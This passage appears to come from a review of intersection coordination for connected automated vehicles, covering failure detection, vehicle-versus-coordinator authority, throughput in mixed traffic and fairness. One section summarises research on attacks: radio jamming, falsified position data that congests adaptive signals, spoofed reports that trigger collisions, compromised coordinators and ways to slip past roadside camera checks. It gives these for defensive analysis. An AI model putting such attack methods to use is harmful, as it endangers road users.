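- a faulty lane detector that shifted the car sideways
- a car travelling at 0.5 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s
- a person driving recklessly by remote control

On recorded data, the most accurate version classified 98 percent of cases correctly. When the researchers ran it live in the model city, its accuracy fell to 84 percent. It recognised 95 percent of the reckless manual driving but only 69 percent of the speeding. A simple speed limit check caught all the speeding but recognised the faulty lane detector only 8 percent of the time.

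The more serious problem is false alarms. The live system wrongly classified normal driving as dangerous 16 percent of the time. Suppose one vehicle in 100 is failing and the system detects 84 percent of the failing vehicles. If it checked 10,000 vehicles once each, it would raise 84 correct alarms and 1,584 false ones, so only about one alarm in 20 would be correct. A coordinator that stopped all traffic at every alarm would hardly ever let anyone through. It could instead require several alarms in a row before stopping traffic, or respond to an alarm by only leaving a larger gap around the vehicle.

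Detecting failures would probably be harder on real roads. In the model city, a motion-capture system supplied exact positions, whereas roadside cameras or lidar would be less accurate. Each failure also lasted for the whole drive, which gave FailureNet time to detect it. FailureNet could not predict a sudden breakdown inside the intersection, and it might miss a driver who approached normally and then ran a red light.

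### Who should have the last word?

Sometimes the coordinator's plan requires a CAV to keep going when its own sensors indicate that it should brake. The designers have to decide in advance whether the CAV should follow the plan or its sensors.

The best argument for the coordinator is that it can monitor the whole intersection and has information about what every CAV is about to do. Au and colleagues' example shows how two vehicles can each make a sensible choice and still collide. Dresner and Stone object to the all-stop policy for a similar reason, which is that a car that brakes to protect itself may become an obstacle for others. They let their CAVs brake anyway, because they saw no way to stop self-interested vehicles from doing so.

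The supervisors described earlier give a central computer even more authority, since it can override a human driver. *An Algorithm for Supervised Driving of Cooperative Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (Extended)* (2017) argues that drivers will accept such a system only if it is unobtrusive and intervenes only when necessary.

The argument for letting a vehicle act on its own is that it may detect a danger first and have no time to consult the coordinator. At the crossing with five vehicles, suppose the CAV from the north stalls during its left turn, 10 m inside the intersection on the path of the CAV from the south. The second CAV is 12 m from the line and travelling at 15 m/s. It has 22 m to stop and needs 18.75 m when braking at 6 m/s², which leaves 0.22 seconds to react. It might react in time using its own sensors, but if it relied on the coordinator, and the coordinator took a second to detect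 the problem and send a warning, it would hit the stalled car.

The coordinator may also have no information about something in the road. In *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025), the coordinator only stores and shares information, and each CAV plans its own trajectory. If a CAV detects a pedestrian who has stepped out unexpectedly, it calculates an area to avoid from its own speed, the pedestrian's speed and direction, and the distance between them. It acts immediately, and the other CAVs replan around it. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos tested this in simulation and assumed negligible communication delay, so a real CAV might have to brake before the vehicles around it had new plans.

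Vehicles also need a clear way to withdraw from a plan, as the Ulm planner allows. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have paid much less attention to ending agreements between vehicles than to starting them. In the paper's simulated motorway traffic, a car planning to change lanes sends another car a request to make room. If it abandons the lane change, it repeats a cancellation message every 0.1 seconds until the other car responds or time runs out. This halved the average time that cars spent in failed or cancelled agreements. At an intersection, the coordinator would also need to confirm that the vehicle had stopped before giving its slot to another.

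The right response seems to depend mostly on where the vehicle is. Before its point of no return, the vehicle can stop safely at the line, so either it or the coordinator should be able to prevent it from entering. After that point, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing, so the vehicle should normally follow the coordinator's plan. It should still be free to brake for something directly in its path, especially in mixed traffic, where human drivers can already brake whenever they like and the coordinator's plan depends on guesses about what they will do.

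This freedom is useful only if the vehicle has enough room to stop. In the tile example, car B reaches the shared tile 0.1 seconds after A leaves it. If A broke down on the tile, B would need 18.75 m to stop, even if it reacted instantly. To be able to stop in time, B would have to stay at least that far back until A had left, which would increase the gap from 0.1 seconds to at least 1.25 seconds.

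## Can the coordinator be deceived or attacked?

Someone could also cause failures like these on purpose. How much harm they could do depends mainly on what they control.

| What the attacker controls | What they can do | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only a radio | Block messages, or send messages without a valid signature | Mostly delay, though a CAV that loses signal information may run a red light |
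| A vehicle with a valid identity | Lie about its position, speed, arrival time or destination | Mostly delay, but collisions if other vehicles rely on the lie |
| Several valid identities | Tell the same lies and invent extra vehicles | The same, on a larger scale |
| The coordinator | Give CAVs conflicting permissions and change the signal timing | Collisions as well as delay |

### Blocking the radio

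Blocking reservation messages mostly causes delay, because a CAV without a Confirm stops at the line. Blocking can do more harm at a traffic light if CAVs depend on radio messages to learn the light's colour.

Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026), in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, simulated a road in South Carolina where an attacker flooded the vehicles' receivers with junk messages. They tested two fallbacks for CAVs that lost the traffic signal information. When these CAVs made a controlled stop before the line, the attack caused no statistically significant increase in red-light running. When they instead kept driving on adaptive cruise control, CAVs ran red lights 1.7 times as often as without the attack. Under this second fallback, the attack also made aggressive human drivers nearby brake hard more often, but it had almost no such effect on cautious ones.

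These CAVs relied entirely on the radio to decide whether to stop or go. A CAV that could also read the traffic lights with a camera should do better.

The simulated radio channel was already crowded before the attack. With a CAV share of 10 percent, only 61 percent of signal messages arrived, and with a share of 90 percent, only 26 percent did. The attack cut that 26 percent to about 18 percent, so it made less difference when there were many CAVs. The channel performed much worse than in Arockiasamy and Vinel's simulation, where regular broadcasts remained workable.

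### How one vehicle can jam an intersection

An attacker who controls a vehicle with a valid identity can send false data under a genuine signature. The best-known study of this is *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018). It examines I-SIG, a US government-sponsored system that adjusts traffic lights using the positions and speeds that connected vehicles broadcast. I-SIG controls only the lights, and the connected vehicles can have human drivers. In earlier tests, it had reduced total delay by 26.6 percent.

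In the simulations, a single vehicle, which could be parked nearby, sent false data about its position and speed. When every vehicle was connected, this increased the total delay by an average of 68.1 percent. If I-SIG normally cuts delay to 73.4 percent of its original level, the attack raises it to

0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.23

times that level. The intersection would be better off without I-SIG.

One vehicle could distort the signal plan, even though the system minimises the total delay of more than 100. The roadside computer was slow, so the developers limited each plan to two stages. This gave each movement only one green, which had to serve every expected vehicle. A vehicle that claimed it would arrive very late could therefore keep the light green for a nearly empty lane while other drivers waited. Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage".

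Without an attack, planning fewer than five stages was a reasonable shortcut, because it added only 6.5 percent to total delay compared with planning five. With five stages, the system could leave a late vehicle for the next green, and the attack added only 11.5 percent to total delay.

Longer plans did not solve the problem in traffic that included unconnected vehicles. When fewer than 95 percent of vehicles are connected, I-SIG estimates where the others are. It finds the last stopped connected vehicle in each lane and assumes a queue fills the space in front of it, with one vehicle every 6.56 m. A false report of one vehicle stopped 100 m from the line would add a queue of about 15 vehicles.

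Chen and colleagues also simulated an hour of continuous attack at a real intersection. The table shows the increase in total delay.

| Share of vehicles that are connected | Two-stage plans | Five-stage plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

With five-stage plans and some unconnected vehicles, queues of left-turning cars overflowed and blocked the lanes beside them. During the jam in one simulation, about 22 percent of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

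The attack caused delay rather than collisions because it could change only the order and length of the green phases, and the signal hardware limited their length. Keeping the algorithm secret may not help much. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who has no access to I-SIG's control logic but learns an approximation of it, in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*.

A reservation coordinator has a similar weakness, because a vehicle could reserve tiles and never turn up. In the earlier tile example, if car A's reservation were false, it would keep car B out for 1.33 seconds. The coordinator could refuse further requests from any identity that repeatedly did this. A vehicle that cancelled its reservation and crossed anyway would be more dangerous, since the coordinator might already have given the tiles to another vehicle. An attacker inside the vehicle would risk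 being in the crash too, which should deter most people but not someone controlling the vehicle remotely.

### When vehicles act on false reports

False data is more likely to cause a collision when it directly affects how other vehicles drive. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated 76 kinds of attack in traffic with 1,870 vehicles. A fifth of the vehicles were attackers, and 150 of the others adjusted their speed in response to messages. There were 66 collisions without an attack and 105 when the attackers falsified their speed and related data. In one case, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 m/s, and the vehicle behind accelerated from almost a standstill and hit it.

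Gaber and colleagues ran the simulation without protections that a real CAV should have. They disabled message security and switched off the simulator's safe-speed check while a vehicle was acting on messages. They also used only one set of random seeds, and four of the ten attack runs had fewer collisions than the run without an attack. The collision totals therefore don't reliably indicate real crash rates, but the example shows why a CAV should not follow a message that conflicts with its own sensor data.

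A false message can also affect vehicles through accurate messages from other vehicles. In another case, a stationary attacker falsely reported that it was accelerating, so the first vehicle to receive the message moved off. A second vehicle then moved off in response to the first vehicle's report of its own movement, which a check for false messages would not have flagged because it was true.

### What a signature can't prove

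The main defence against outsiders is a digital signature on every message. In the US, the Security and Credential Management System issues certificates that let receivers check these signatures. A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, so an attacker who has a radio but no certificate can't send valid messages from vehicles that don't exist. Certificates could also prove special status, which would stop ordinary cars from using the emergency-vehicle flag in a Request. But a vehicle with a valid certificate can still sign a message that gives a false position.

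Detecting that lie requires evidence the sender doesn't control. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes that each vehicle compare the positions it receives with its own lidar and radar data. If weather or buildings block the sensors, the vehicle treats every position report as suspicious. This is cautious but causes more false alarms.

A mismatch can occur without anyone lying. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) reports that satellite-positioning errors alone can make a CAV detect "ghost vehicles" that don't exist. Some lies are also hard to detect by looking for inconsistent data. *Evaluating Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic Environments* (2021) describes two such attacks on merging vehicles.

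Another approach is to make vehicles earn trust. In Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the coordinator repeatedly checks whether each CAV's reports obey the laws of motion and the rules of the crossing. It calculates a trust score

τ = R / (R + P + h)

where R is the evidence in the vehicle's favour, P is the evidence against it and h is a constant. Older evidence gradually counts for less, and a violation counts for much more than a passed check. If h is 2, a CAV with R = 8 and no violations has a score of 0.8. A violation that adds 10 to P cuts the score to 0.4.

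The coordinator normally tells a CAV to keep a safe distance from the vehicle that crosses just before it. If that vehicle has a low trust score, the CAV must also keep a safe distance from the one before that, and so on back to the first trusted vehicle. A fake vehicle in the queue therefore can't hide a real one. Each CAV also uses its own sensors. But every vehicle starts with a score of zero and can raise it only while approaching the intersection, and an HDV sends no reports that the coordinator could use to calculate a score.

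### Checking claims with roadside cameras

Roadside cameras can check a vehicle's claims without relying on other vehicles, but their range is short. Shen, Wan and colleagues report in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* that traffic cameras can typically detect vehicles up to about 100 m away, while the radio link reaches more than 300 m. An attacker can therefore avoid the check by claiming to be beyond the cameras' range.

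Shen and colleagues developed a detector for I-SIG that extends the check in three steps:

1. Compare each report with the camera data where the cameras can detect the vehicle. Farther away, estimate where the vehicle should be from the vehicle in front and a model of how drivers follow one another.
2. Pick the five vehicles whose reports differ most from these positions.
3. Recalculate the signal plan without each of the five in turn. If removing one reduces the total delay by more than a set amount, flag it as a likely attacker.

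HDVs beyond the cameras' range make the first step harder. Suppose a connected vehicle reports that it has stopped 200 m from the line, and no vehicle has been detected in front of it. It might be lying, or it might be behind an HDV that sends no data. The detector can wait six seconds for HDVs to come into view and then work out where they were. At 15 m/s, a vehicle covers 90 m in that time, so one that started 200 m away would still be out of range.

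Shen and colleagues tested the detector against attacks from the 2018 study. With a threshold that produced false alarms for 5 percent of legitimate signal plans, the detector caught every attack when all vehicles were connected. It caught 99.1 percent when 75 or 50 percent were connected, but only 85.6 percent when 25 percent were.

They attribute most of this decline to honest vehicles in congested traffic. For example, a connected car might stop in an empty lane while waiting to move into the queue in the next lane. I-SIG then assumes that HDVs fill the lane in front of the car, as it would after a false report. The simulations produced 70 to 140 signal plans every 4,000 seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent means about three to six false alarms an hour. Combining the results from several plans should reduce this number.

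The calculation took up to about 15 seconds on a small computer. This is fast enough for I-SIG, because the jams took around 18 minutes to build up, but far too slow to check a reservation that H-AIM grants 3.5 seconds ahead.

Mixed traffic also makes it harder to check claims within the cameras' range. If every vehicle were a CAV, the coordinator could match each message to one detected vehicle, and any unmatched message or vehicle would be suspicious. With HDVs present, it is normal for a vehicle to send nothing. H-AIM only compares the number of vehicles in a lane with the number of requests, so an attacker could hide an HDV by falsely claiming to be in its lane. If the HDV were the only vehicle there, the coordinator would count one vehicle and one request and conclude that there was no HDV. It might then let a CAV cross the HDV's path. Matching each request to a particular vehicle's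 position and speed would make this attack much harder.

### If an attacker controls the coordinator

An attacker who controlled the coordinator could cause a collision by giving two CAVs conflicting permissions. At the crossing with five vehicles, the attacker could send the CAVs from the north and south into the same conflict zone, but couldn't send a false Confirm to the car from the east or the van, whose drivers respond only to the lights and what they see. The attacker can command fewer vehicles when more of them are HDVs, though a misdirected CAV could still hit an HDV.

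At an intersection with traffic lights, the attacker might instead try to give conflicting directions a green. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that weak passwords allowed attackers to control a deployed signal system remotely. A separate, hard-wired conflict monitor protects against conflicting greens. It measures the voltage reaching the lamps and sets the lights flashing if the greens that are on together aren't a combination allowed by a fixed list. In many signal cabinets, technicians set this list with physical connections on a card, so an attacker can't change it over a network.

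The monitor can't prevent bad timing that causes a jam, and it doesn't check radio messages. FCFS-Light allows CAVs to cross on red, so a false Confirm would not change the lamps. The independent check suggested earlier for each Confirm could withstand an attack only if it ran on a separate computer that added its own signature, and if CAVs rejected any Confirm without that signature.

In *NWADE* (2022), Kang, Yu and colleagues have the vehicles check the coordinator's plans. The coordinator sends every CAV a signed batch of travel plans, including those of other vehicles. Each batch contains a short code calculated from the previous batch, so the coordinator can't secretly change an old plan. A CAV checks the signature, the code and whether any plans would cause a collision. If it finds a problem, it stops following the coordinator, leaves the intersection on its own and warns the others.

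The CAVs also monitor one another. If one strays from its plan, a nearby CAV reports it, and the coordinator can confirm the report using its own cameras or data from other vehicles. In simulations of fully automated traffic, the system detected every deviation when the coordinator had not been compromised, even with ten malicious vehicles. When the coordinator was colluding with malicious vehicles, the detection rate stayed above 80 percent. Detection took less than 0.36 seconds, in which a car at 80 km/h travels 8 m.

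Majority votes are vulnerable if an attacker controls enough vehicles. In one example, Kang and colleagues assume 20 nearby vehicles and a 10 percent chance that the attacker controls each one. They estimate the chance of controlling a majority of 11 as 0.1¹¹, or one in 100 billion. But this estimate treats each vehicle as a separate target, and one software flaw could affect every car of the same model.

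Mixed traffic would weaken the vote further. If only four of the 20 vehicles were CAVs, the attacker would need just three, and the same calculation gives a chance of one in 1,000. HDVs also have no travel plans to check, so a dishonest coordinator could send plans that were compatible with one another but ignored the car from the east. The CAVs would then have to detect that car themselves. Kang and colleagues leave mixed traffic for future work.

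### Lying to get ahead

Ordinary users might lie to save time. The crudest method is to claim an arrival time the vehicle can't meet. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) rules this out by requiring each vehicle to cross exactly when the coordinator tells it to. The paper shows that vehicles can still gain by lying about when they would like to cross.

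In this model, the coordinator considers two requests together and lets the vehicle with the earlier preferred time go first. Neither vehicle wants to be early or late. Suppose crossing takes 4 seconds, and car 1 prefers to start crossing at 10 seconds and car 2 at 11. If both are honest, car 1 goes at 10 seconds and car 2 goes at 14, 3 seconds late. If car 2 claims to prefer 9.9 seconds, it goes first and is only 1.1 seconds early, while car 1 has to wait until 13.9.

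Car 1 can keep its place only by reporting a false time too. Once it reports a time just under 9 seconds, car 2 no longer gains by going first, because it would have to cross more than 2 seconds early to do so, but would be just under 2 seconds late if it went second.

Sayin and colleagues propose a mechanism that collects both vehicles' preferred times and then makes the claims for them. It is designed to minimize the total cost, so in this example car 1 crosses 1.5 seconds early and car 2 crosses 1.5 seconds late. They describe the mechanism as strategy-proof, meaning neither vehicle can gain by reporting a false time. It covers only two vehicles, and they assume that being early or late is equally undesirable for both.

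Users could also exaggerate how much of a hurry they are in. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) tests a system in which vehicles declare how much their time is worth and pay one another for priority. These payments removed any gain from lying, whereas exaggerating was always beneficial without them. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) lets the vehicles at the front of each lane bid for access, under rules that make an honest bid the best strategy.

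Charging each vehicle for the delay it causes others can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose going first would save a car 5 seconds but delay two others by 4 seconds each, and everyone values a second at one cent. If the car had to pay for the delay, it would pay 8 cents to save 5 cents' worth of time, so exaggerating to go first would leave it 3 cents worse off. The driver of an ordinary HDV can't declare a value or make a payment, so in mixed traffic the coordinator would have to choose a value for that driver's time.

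## How many automated vehicles are needed before it helps, and who waits?

A coordinator saves the most time when every vehicle is a CAV. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone simulated a first come, first served policy at a crossing with three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 25 m/s. Even in the heaviest traffic they tried, the average delay was about 0.35 seconds.

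Accepting every request and letting the simulated cars drive through one another gave the least possible delay. First come, first served came close to this minimum. A stop sign run by the same computer added about three seconds of delay in light traffic, and more as traffic grew.

### Adding human drivers

Most of this advantage disappears under FCFS-Light, which gives human drivers ordinary green lights and lets CAVs cross on red where there is space. With the all-lanes lights, average delay fell only slightly as the share of human drivers dropped from 100 to 50 and then 10 percent. Sharon and Stone attribute this small gain to CAVs turning right on red, so there may be no gain where human drivers are also allowed to do that, as in much of the US.

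Delays fell sharply when Dresner and Stone switched to the single-lane lights, but they did this only when 5 percent or fewer of the drivers were human. This limit makes sense because human drivers wait much longer under these lights. With the 10-second greens of the earlier example, the formula for delay at a traffic light gives them an average wait of 50 seconds in the single-lane model's 120-second cycle, compared with 11 seconds in the all-lanes model's 40-second cycle.

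If the single-lane lights removed all delay for CAVs, the average delay over all vehicles would be 2.5 seconds with 5 percent human drivers, much better than 11 seconds, and 25 seconds with 50 percent. The two models break even at about 22 percent human drivers, but the real limit must be lower because CAVs get stuck behind HDVs at red lights. Dresner and Stone's limit of 10 percent therefore seems reasonable.

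### Gains at low CAV shares

H-AIM, which uses sensors to find green lanes with no HDV in them, can help much earlier. Sharon and Stone found that it reduced delay for CAVs even when they made up 1 percent of traffic, but it reduced congestion only when they made up more than 10 percent. The table shows how many vehicles an hour crossed a simulated four-way intersection when 600 an hour arrived in each lane.

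| CAV share | One movement per lane for everyone | More choice for everyone | One movement for HDVs, free choice for CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,989 | 6,242 | 4,983 |
| 10% | 5,065 | 6,309 | 5,075 |
| 50% | 5,367 | 6,514 | 5,804 |

At this intersection, making half the vehicles CAVs raised throughput by 7.6 percent under the strictest rules. Allowing some lanes to serve more than one movement, which would take new lane markings, raised it more, by 25 percent, with no CAVs.

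The lights in these simulations were also a weak baseline, because they followed a fixed cycle of about two minutes regardless of traffic. Parks-Young and Sharon instead compared H-AIM with modern lights that adjust to arriving vehicles, using models of three real intersections in Utah with recorded traffic. The original H-AIM, which needs a fixed cycle, performed worse than these lights until most vehicles were CAVs. Their extended version, which works alongside adjustable lights, never increased delay, and the reduction in delay became statistically significant once CAVs exceeded 15 percent of traffic.

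### Sharing directions or planning the order?

For intersections without traffic lights, the best results by CAV share come from the Ulm planner. Mertens and Buchholz compared it with the same mix of vehicles without coordination, and with a version that only told each CAV which other CAVs would not cross or join its path. This separates the benefit of knowing where others are going from the benefit of changing the order in which vehicles cross.

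| | Waiting, 40% CAVs | Throughput, 40% CAVs | Waiting, 100% CAVs | Throughput, 100% CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 4.58 s | 1,180 per hour | 5.12 s | 1,166 per hour |
| Sharing directions only | −7% | +1% | −23% | +7% |
| CAV due first goes first | −11% | +2% | −53% | +18% |
| Full planner | −13% | +3% | −65% | +19% |

At a CAV share of 40 percent, sharing directions accounts for more than half of the reduction in waiting. When all vehicles are CAVs, it accounts for about a third. The full planner saves each vehicle an average of 0.6 seconds at the 40 percent share and 3.3 seconds when all vehicles are CAVs.

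The gain grows so steeply because both methods need two CAVs whose paths might conflict. If 40 percent of vehicles are CAVs and they mix randomly, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of pairs consist of two CAVs. The planner's 13 percent reduction is a fifth of the 65 percent it achieves when all vehicles are CAVs, which roughly fits this estimate. At a CAV share of 20 percent, only 4 percent of pairs would consist of two CAVs.

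The simple rule of sending whichever CAV is due first also does nearly as well as the full planner when 40 percent of vehicles are CAVs. With only CAVs, the simple rule cut the share of vehicles that stopped by 34 percent. The planner cut it by 14 percent because it makes some vehicles stop to save time overall.

Roundabouts improved the most of any road type, even though they already work well without coordination. Their throughput rose by up to 30 percent, and waiting time fell to about a fifth of what it had been.

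### The results side by side

The next table compares the main designs. The white-phase figures come from Niroumand, who gave them to Traffic Technology Today.

| Design | Result by CAV share | Compared with | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 100%: average delay up to about 0.35 s | Least possible delay | Dresner and Stone's own |
| FCFS-Light | 50–90%: slightly less delay; 95–99%: much less | Ordinary traffic lights | Dresner and Stone's own |
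| H-AIM | 1%: less delay for CAVs; 50%: 7.6% more throughput under the strictest turning rules | Fixed-cycle lights | AIM4 |
| Extended H-AIM | Above 15%: significantly less delay | Lights that adjust to traffic | Modified AIM simulator |
| White phase | 10%: 3% less delay; 50%: 10% less | Same CAV share without the white phase | Vissim |
| Ulm planner | 40%: 13% less waiting; 100%: 65% less | Same CAV share without coordination or lights | DeepSIL |

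These percentages can't be used to rank the designs because their baselines differ. H-AIM was compared with fixed-cycle lights, and its extended version with much better lights. The baselines for the white phase and the Ulm planner already include CAVs, so their figures leave out any benefit or harm from replacing human drivers. In the Ulm simulations, uncoordinated traffic waited longer with 100 percent CAVs than with 40 percent.

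The measures differ as well. Delay includes all time lost to slowing down, but Mertens and Buchholz count waiting only when a vehicle is moving at less than 5 km/h, so a car that slows from 50 to 20 km/h is delayed but not waiting. Their throughput figure rises whenever vehicles get through sooner, because the same few vehicles keep re-entering the simulation, so a 19 percent increase doesn't mean that a full intersection could handle 19 percent more traffic.

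The studies also differ in traffic levels and driver models. Parks-Young and Sharon point out that Dresner and Stone's speed limit of 25 m/s (90 km/h) is uncommonly high for an intersection with lights. They assume that CAVs and HDVs approach the intersection in the same way, whereas the Ulm simulator gives them different driving styles. Zhong and colleagues called for a common test scenario, but these studies still don't share one.

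In *Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* (2022), a single coordinator design reduced average travel time by 5 to 65 percent compared with H-AIM and adjustable lights, depending on the traffic flow. The white phase's 3 percent gain at a low CAV share is puzzling because the abstract NC State University published in 2023 describes a version that doesn't switch the white phase on when there are few CAVs. The figure may come from another version.

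*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* suggests that overall performance stops improving beyond about 60 percent CAVs. Throughput hardly changed with the share of CAVs, ranging from 55.6 to 56.25 vehicles a minute. With only CAVs, the standard deviation over 20 runs was 7 vehicles a minute, so a difference this small could easily be chance. The intersection also seemed to be near capacity throughout, which would leave the coordinator little room to increase the flow.

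### The price of a safety margin

Safety margins help explain why large gains tend to come late. In the earlier tile example, each car occupies the shared tile for 0.67 seconds, so the tile could handle 90 cars a minute with no gap between cars. A gap of 0.25 seconds reduces this to about 65, and a gap of two seconds to about 22.

Suppose a coordinator leaves 0.25 seconds between two CAVs but two seconds if either vehicle is an HDV. If CAVs make up a fraction p of the traffic and arrive in random order, the average time per vehicle in seconds is

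0.67 + 0.25p² + 2(1 − p²)

| CAV share | Vehicles a minute over the tile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5 |
| 40% | 25.1 |
| 60% | 29.5 |
| 90% | 48.0 |
| 100% | 65.5 |

Half of the total gain comes only after the CAV share passes 86 percent. This calculation covers one tile with cars at full speed and is not a forecast for a whole intersection. A coordinator could improve on this result by letting several CAVs cross in a row, which would reduce the number of long gaps but make some HDVs wait longer.

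Shrinking the gap around human-driven vehicles would raise capacity at every share of automated vehicles, but it would leave less room for a driver who does something unexpected. Better predictions could make a smaller gap safe, but the Ulm planner's predictions ten seconds ahead are still too imprecise for that.

Uncertainty about when the lights will change causes a similar problem. Parks-Young and Sharon give an example of a green light that can last from 5 to 12 seconds, depending on how many vehicles arrive. Because the coordinator can't predict when it will end, it has to protect the paths of both the current green and the next one for at least the seven seconds in between. This leaves CAVs less space than a fixed cycle would, but without this precaution the coordinator could send a CAV into the path of an HDV with a green light.

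### When traffic lights do better

Reservations can increase delay even with no human drivers. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) gives several examples in which traffic lights cause less delay than first-come, first-served reservations.

In the simplest case, a main road with three lanes crosses a side road with one. In each six-second step, the intersection can let through six vehicles from the main road, two from the side road, or a mixture. One side-road vehicle therefore uses as much capacity as three main-road vehicles. Six main-road and two side-road vehicles arrive in each of the first two steps, and none arrive after that.

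A traffic light that favours the main road lets all 12 main-road vehicles through in the first two steps. The four side-road vehicles go through in the next two steps, each vehicle 12 seconds late. A first-come, first-served rule lets three main-road vehicles and one side-road vehicle through in every step.

| | Traffic light | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, main road | 0 s | 6 s |
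| Average delay, side road | 12 s | 6 s |
| Total delay, all 16 vehicles | 48 s | 96 s |

Treating every vehicle equally doubles the total delay, because each side-road vehicle that goes early holds up three others.

In another example, drivers choose between a main road that takes 80 seconds and a side road that takes 60, and the two meet again at an intersection. At first, a traffic light there delays side-road traffic by nearly 30 seconds on average, so everyone takes the main road and traffic flows freely. Replacing the light with reservations removes most of that delay, and everyone switches to the side road. It can carry only 1,200 vehicles an hour, but 1,800 arrive, so a queue forms before the fork and grows by 600 vehicles an hour. Drivers who reach the fork still find the side road clear, so they keep choosing it. To prevent this, the coordinator would have to delay or charge side-road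 vehicles even when nothing is crossing their path.

Levin and colleagues also simulated parts of Austin, Texas, with only CAVs. Around the junction of Lamar and 38th Street, where several intersections are close together, reservations lengthened the average trip at full demand from 26.4 to 32.5 minutes. The reservations probably gave side roads too much priority and broke up groups of cars that coordinated traffic lights would have let through together. Across the whole downtown network, where most intersections join similar roads and vehicles could avoid congested ones, reservations cut the average trip from 15.5 to 7.5 minutes.

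These results are evidence against first come, first served more than against coordinators in general. A coordinator can imitate any traffic light, so it never has to do worse than one. In *Intersection Coordination with Priority-Based Search for Autonomous Vehicles*, Li, Hoang and colleagues search through different priority orders and get substantially better results than first come, first served, with only slightly more computing time. In *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Levin and Boyles found that much of the benefit of auctioning crossing times had little to do with the bids. It came from making the order more random, which gave longer queues a larger share of the intersection.

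### Who waits longest?

Under FCFS-Light, human drivers wait longer than CAVs. With half the vehicles human-driven and all-lanes lights, the difference was slight, and human drivers did no worse than at an ordinary light. With 5 percent human drivers and single-lane lights, they waited longer than at an ordinary light unless traffic was heavy. Dresner and Stone argue that the benefit to the other 95 percent far outweighs this extra delay. That is true on average, but people who can't afford a new car might be the last to drive an old one, and they would do most of the extra waiting.

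To encourage people to buy CAVs early on, Sharon and Stone recommend the turning rules that restrict human drivers but not CAVs. Human drivers waited longer under these rules in medium and heavy traffic. When Parks-Young and Sharon tried similar rules at the Utah intersections, the rules often increased overall delay, partly because CAVs waiting to make unusual turns blocked their lanes.

In one case, two CAVs facing each other were both waiting to turn left from lanes where human drivers could only go straight. Each had an HDV behind it. The coordinator had to protect the straight paths of those two HDVs, so it let neither CAV turn, and the CAVs blocked the HDVs. All four vehicles were stuck until the lights changed. Giving all vehicles the same turning rules, with no left turns across oncoming traffic on green, prevents this.

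If the coordinator considers only total delay, a vehicle on a quiet side road may wait indefinitely because stopping a busy main road for one car would add too much delay. Traffic engineers call this starvation. Dresner and Stone require that every vehicle eventually cross, even if leaving it stranded would be better for the rest.

The extra weight that the Ulm planner gives to waiting vehicles reduces this risk. The weight is

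w = 1 + t/10

where t is the number of seconds the vehicle has spent below 10 km/h. Suppose letting a side-road CAV go first would save it 5 seconds but cost the main road 12, including the planner's penalty for changing the order. At first the planner leaves it waiting. After 14 seconds its weight reaches 2.4, so its 5 seconds count as 12, and any further wait tips the balance.

This makes starvation less likely but doesn't set a maximum wait. The weight returns to 1 if the vehicle creeps forward at more than 10 km/h, and when the main road is busier, letting the vehicle in delays more traffic. The planner can only change the order of two CAVs, so it can't make a CAV give way to a waiting HDV or stop a stream of HDVs for any vehicle.

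Sharing the waiting more evenly between directions can also reduce throughput. Where a road narrows and one direction has priority, a steady stream in that direction already makes the best use of the space. The planner sometimes let vehicles from the other direction through, which cut average waiting by about 10 percent but lowered throughput and made more vehicles stop.

*PAIM* (Bashiri, Jafarzadeh and Fleming, 2018) builds this choice into the coordinator's objective, which combines total delay with the variance in delay, a measure of how unequal the waits are. In Levin and colleagues' example of the main road and side road, first come, first served reduces the variance from 27 to 18 but doubles the total delay. Whether that is better depends on how much weight the designer gives to equality.

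### People on foot and on bicycles

Most of these comparisons leave out pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the coordinators look better than they would on a city street. At a walking speed of 1.2 m/s, a person needs about 17 seconds to cross a 20 m road. If the coordinator stopped traffic on that road for 17 seconds every two minutes, the average delay per vehicle would be at least

17² / (2 × 120) ≈ 1.2 seconds

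This is more than three times the 0.35 seconds that Dresner and Stone measured without pedestrians, and it excludes the time queues take to clear.

Some designs include pedestrians, but usually no human drivers. In *Simulation-Based Evaluation of a New Integrated Intersection Control Scheme* (2020), a coordinator for CAVs and pedestrians substantially reduced vehicle delay and slightly shortened pedestrians' waits. It worked in low, medium and high traffic but needed improvement when vehicle demand was very high. Niels, Bogenberger and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to cyclists in *Optimization-Based Autonomous Intersection Management* and simulate a real site, again with 100 percent CAVs.

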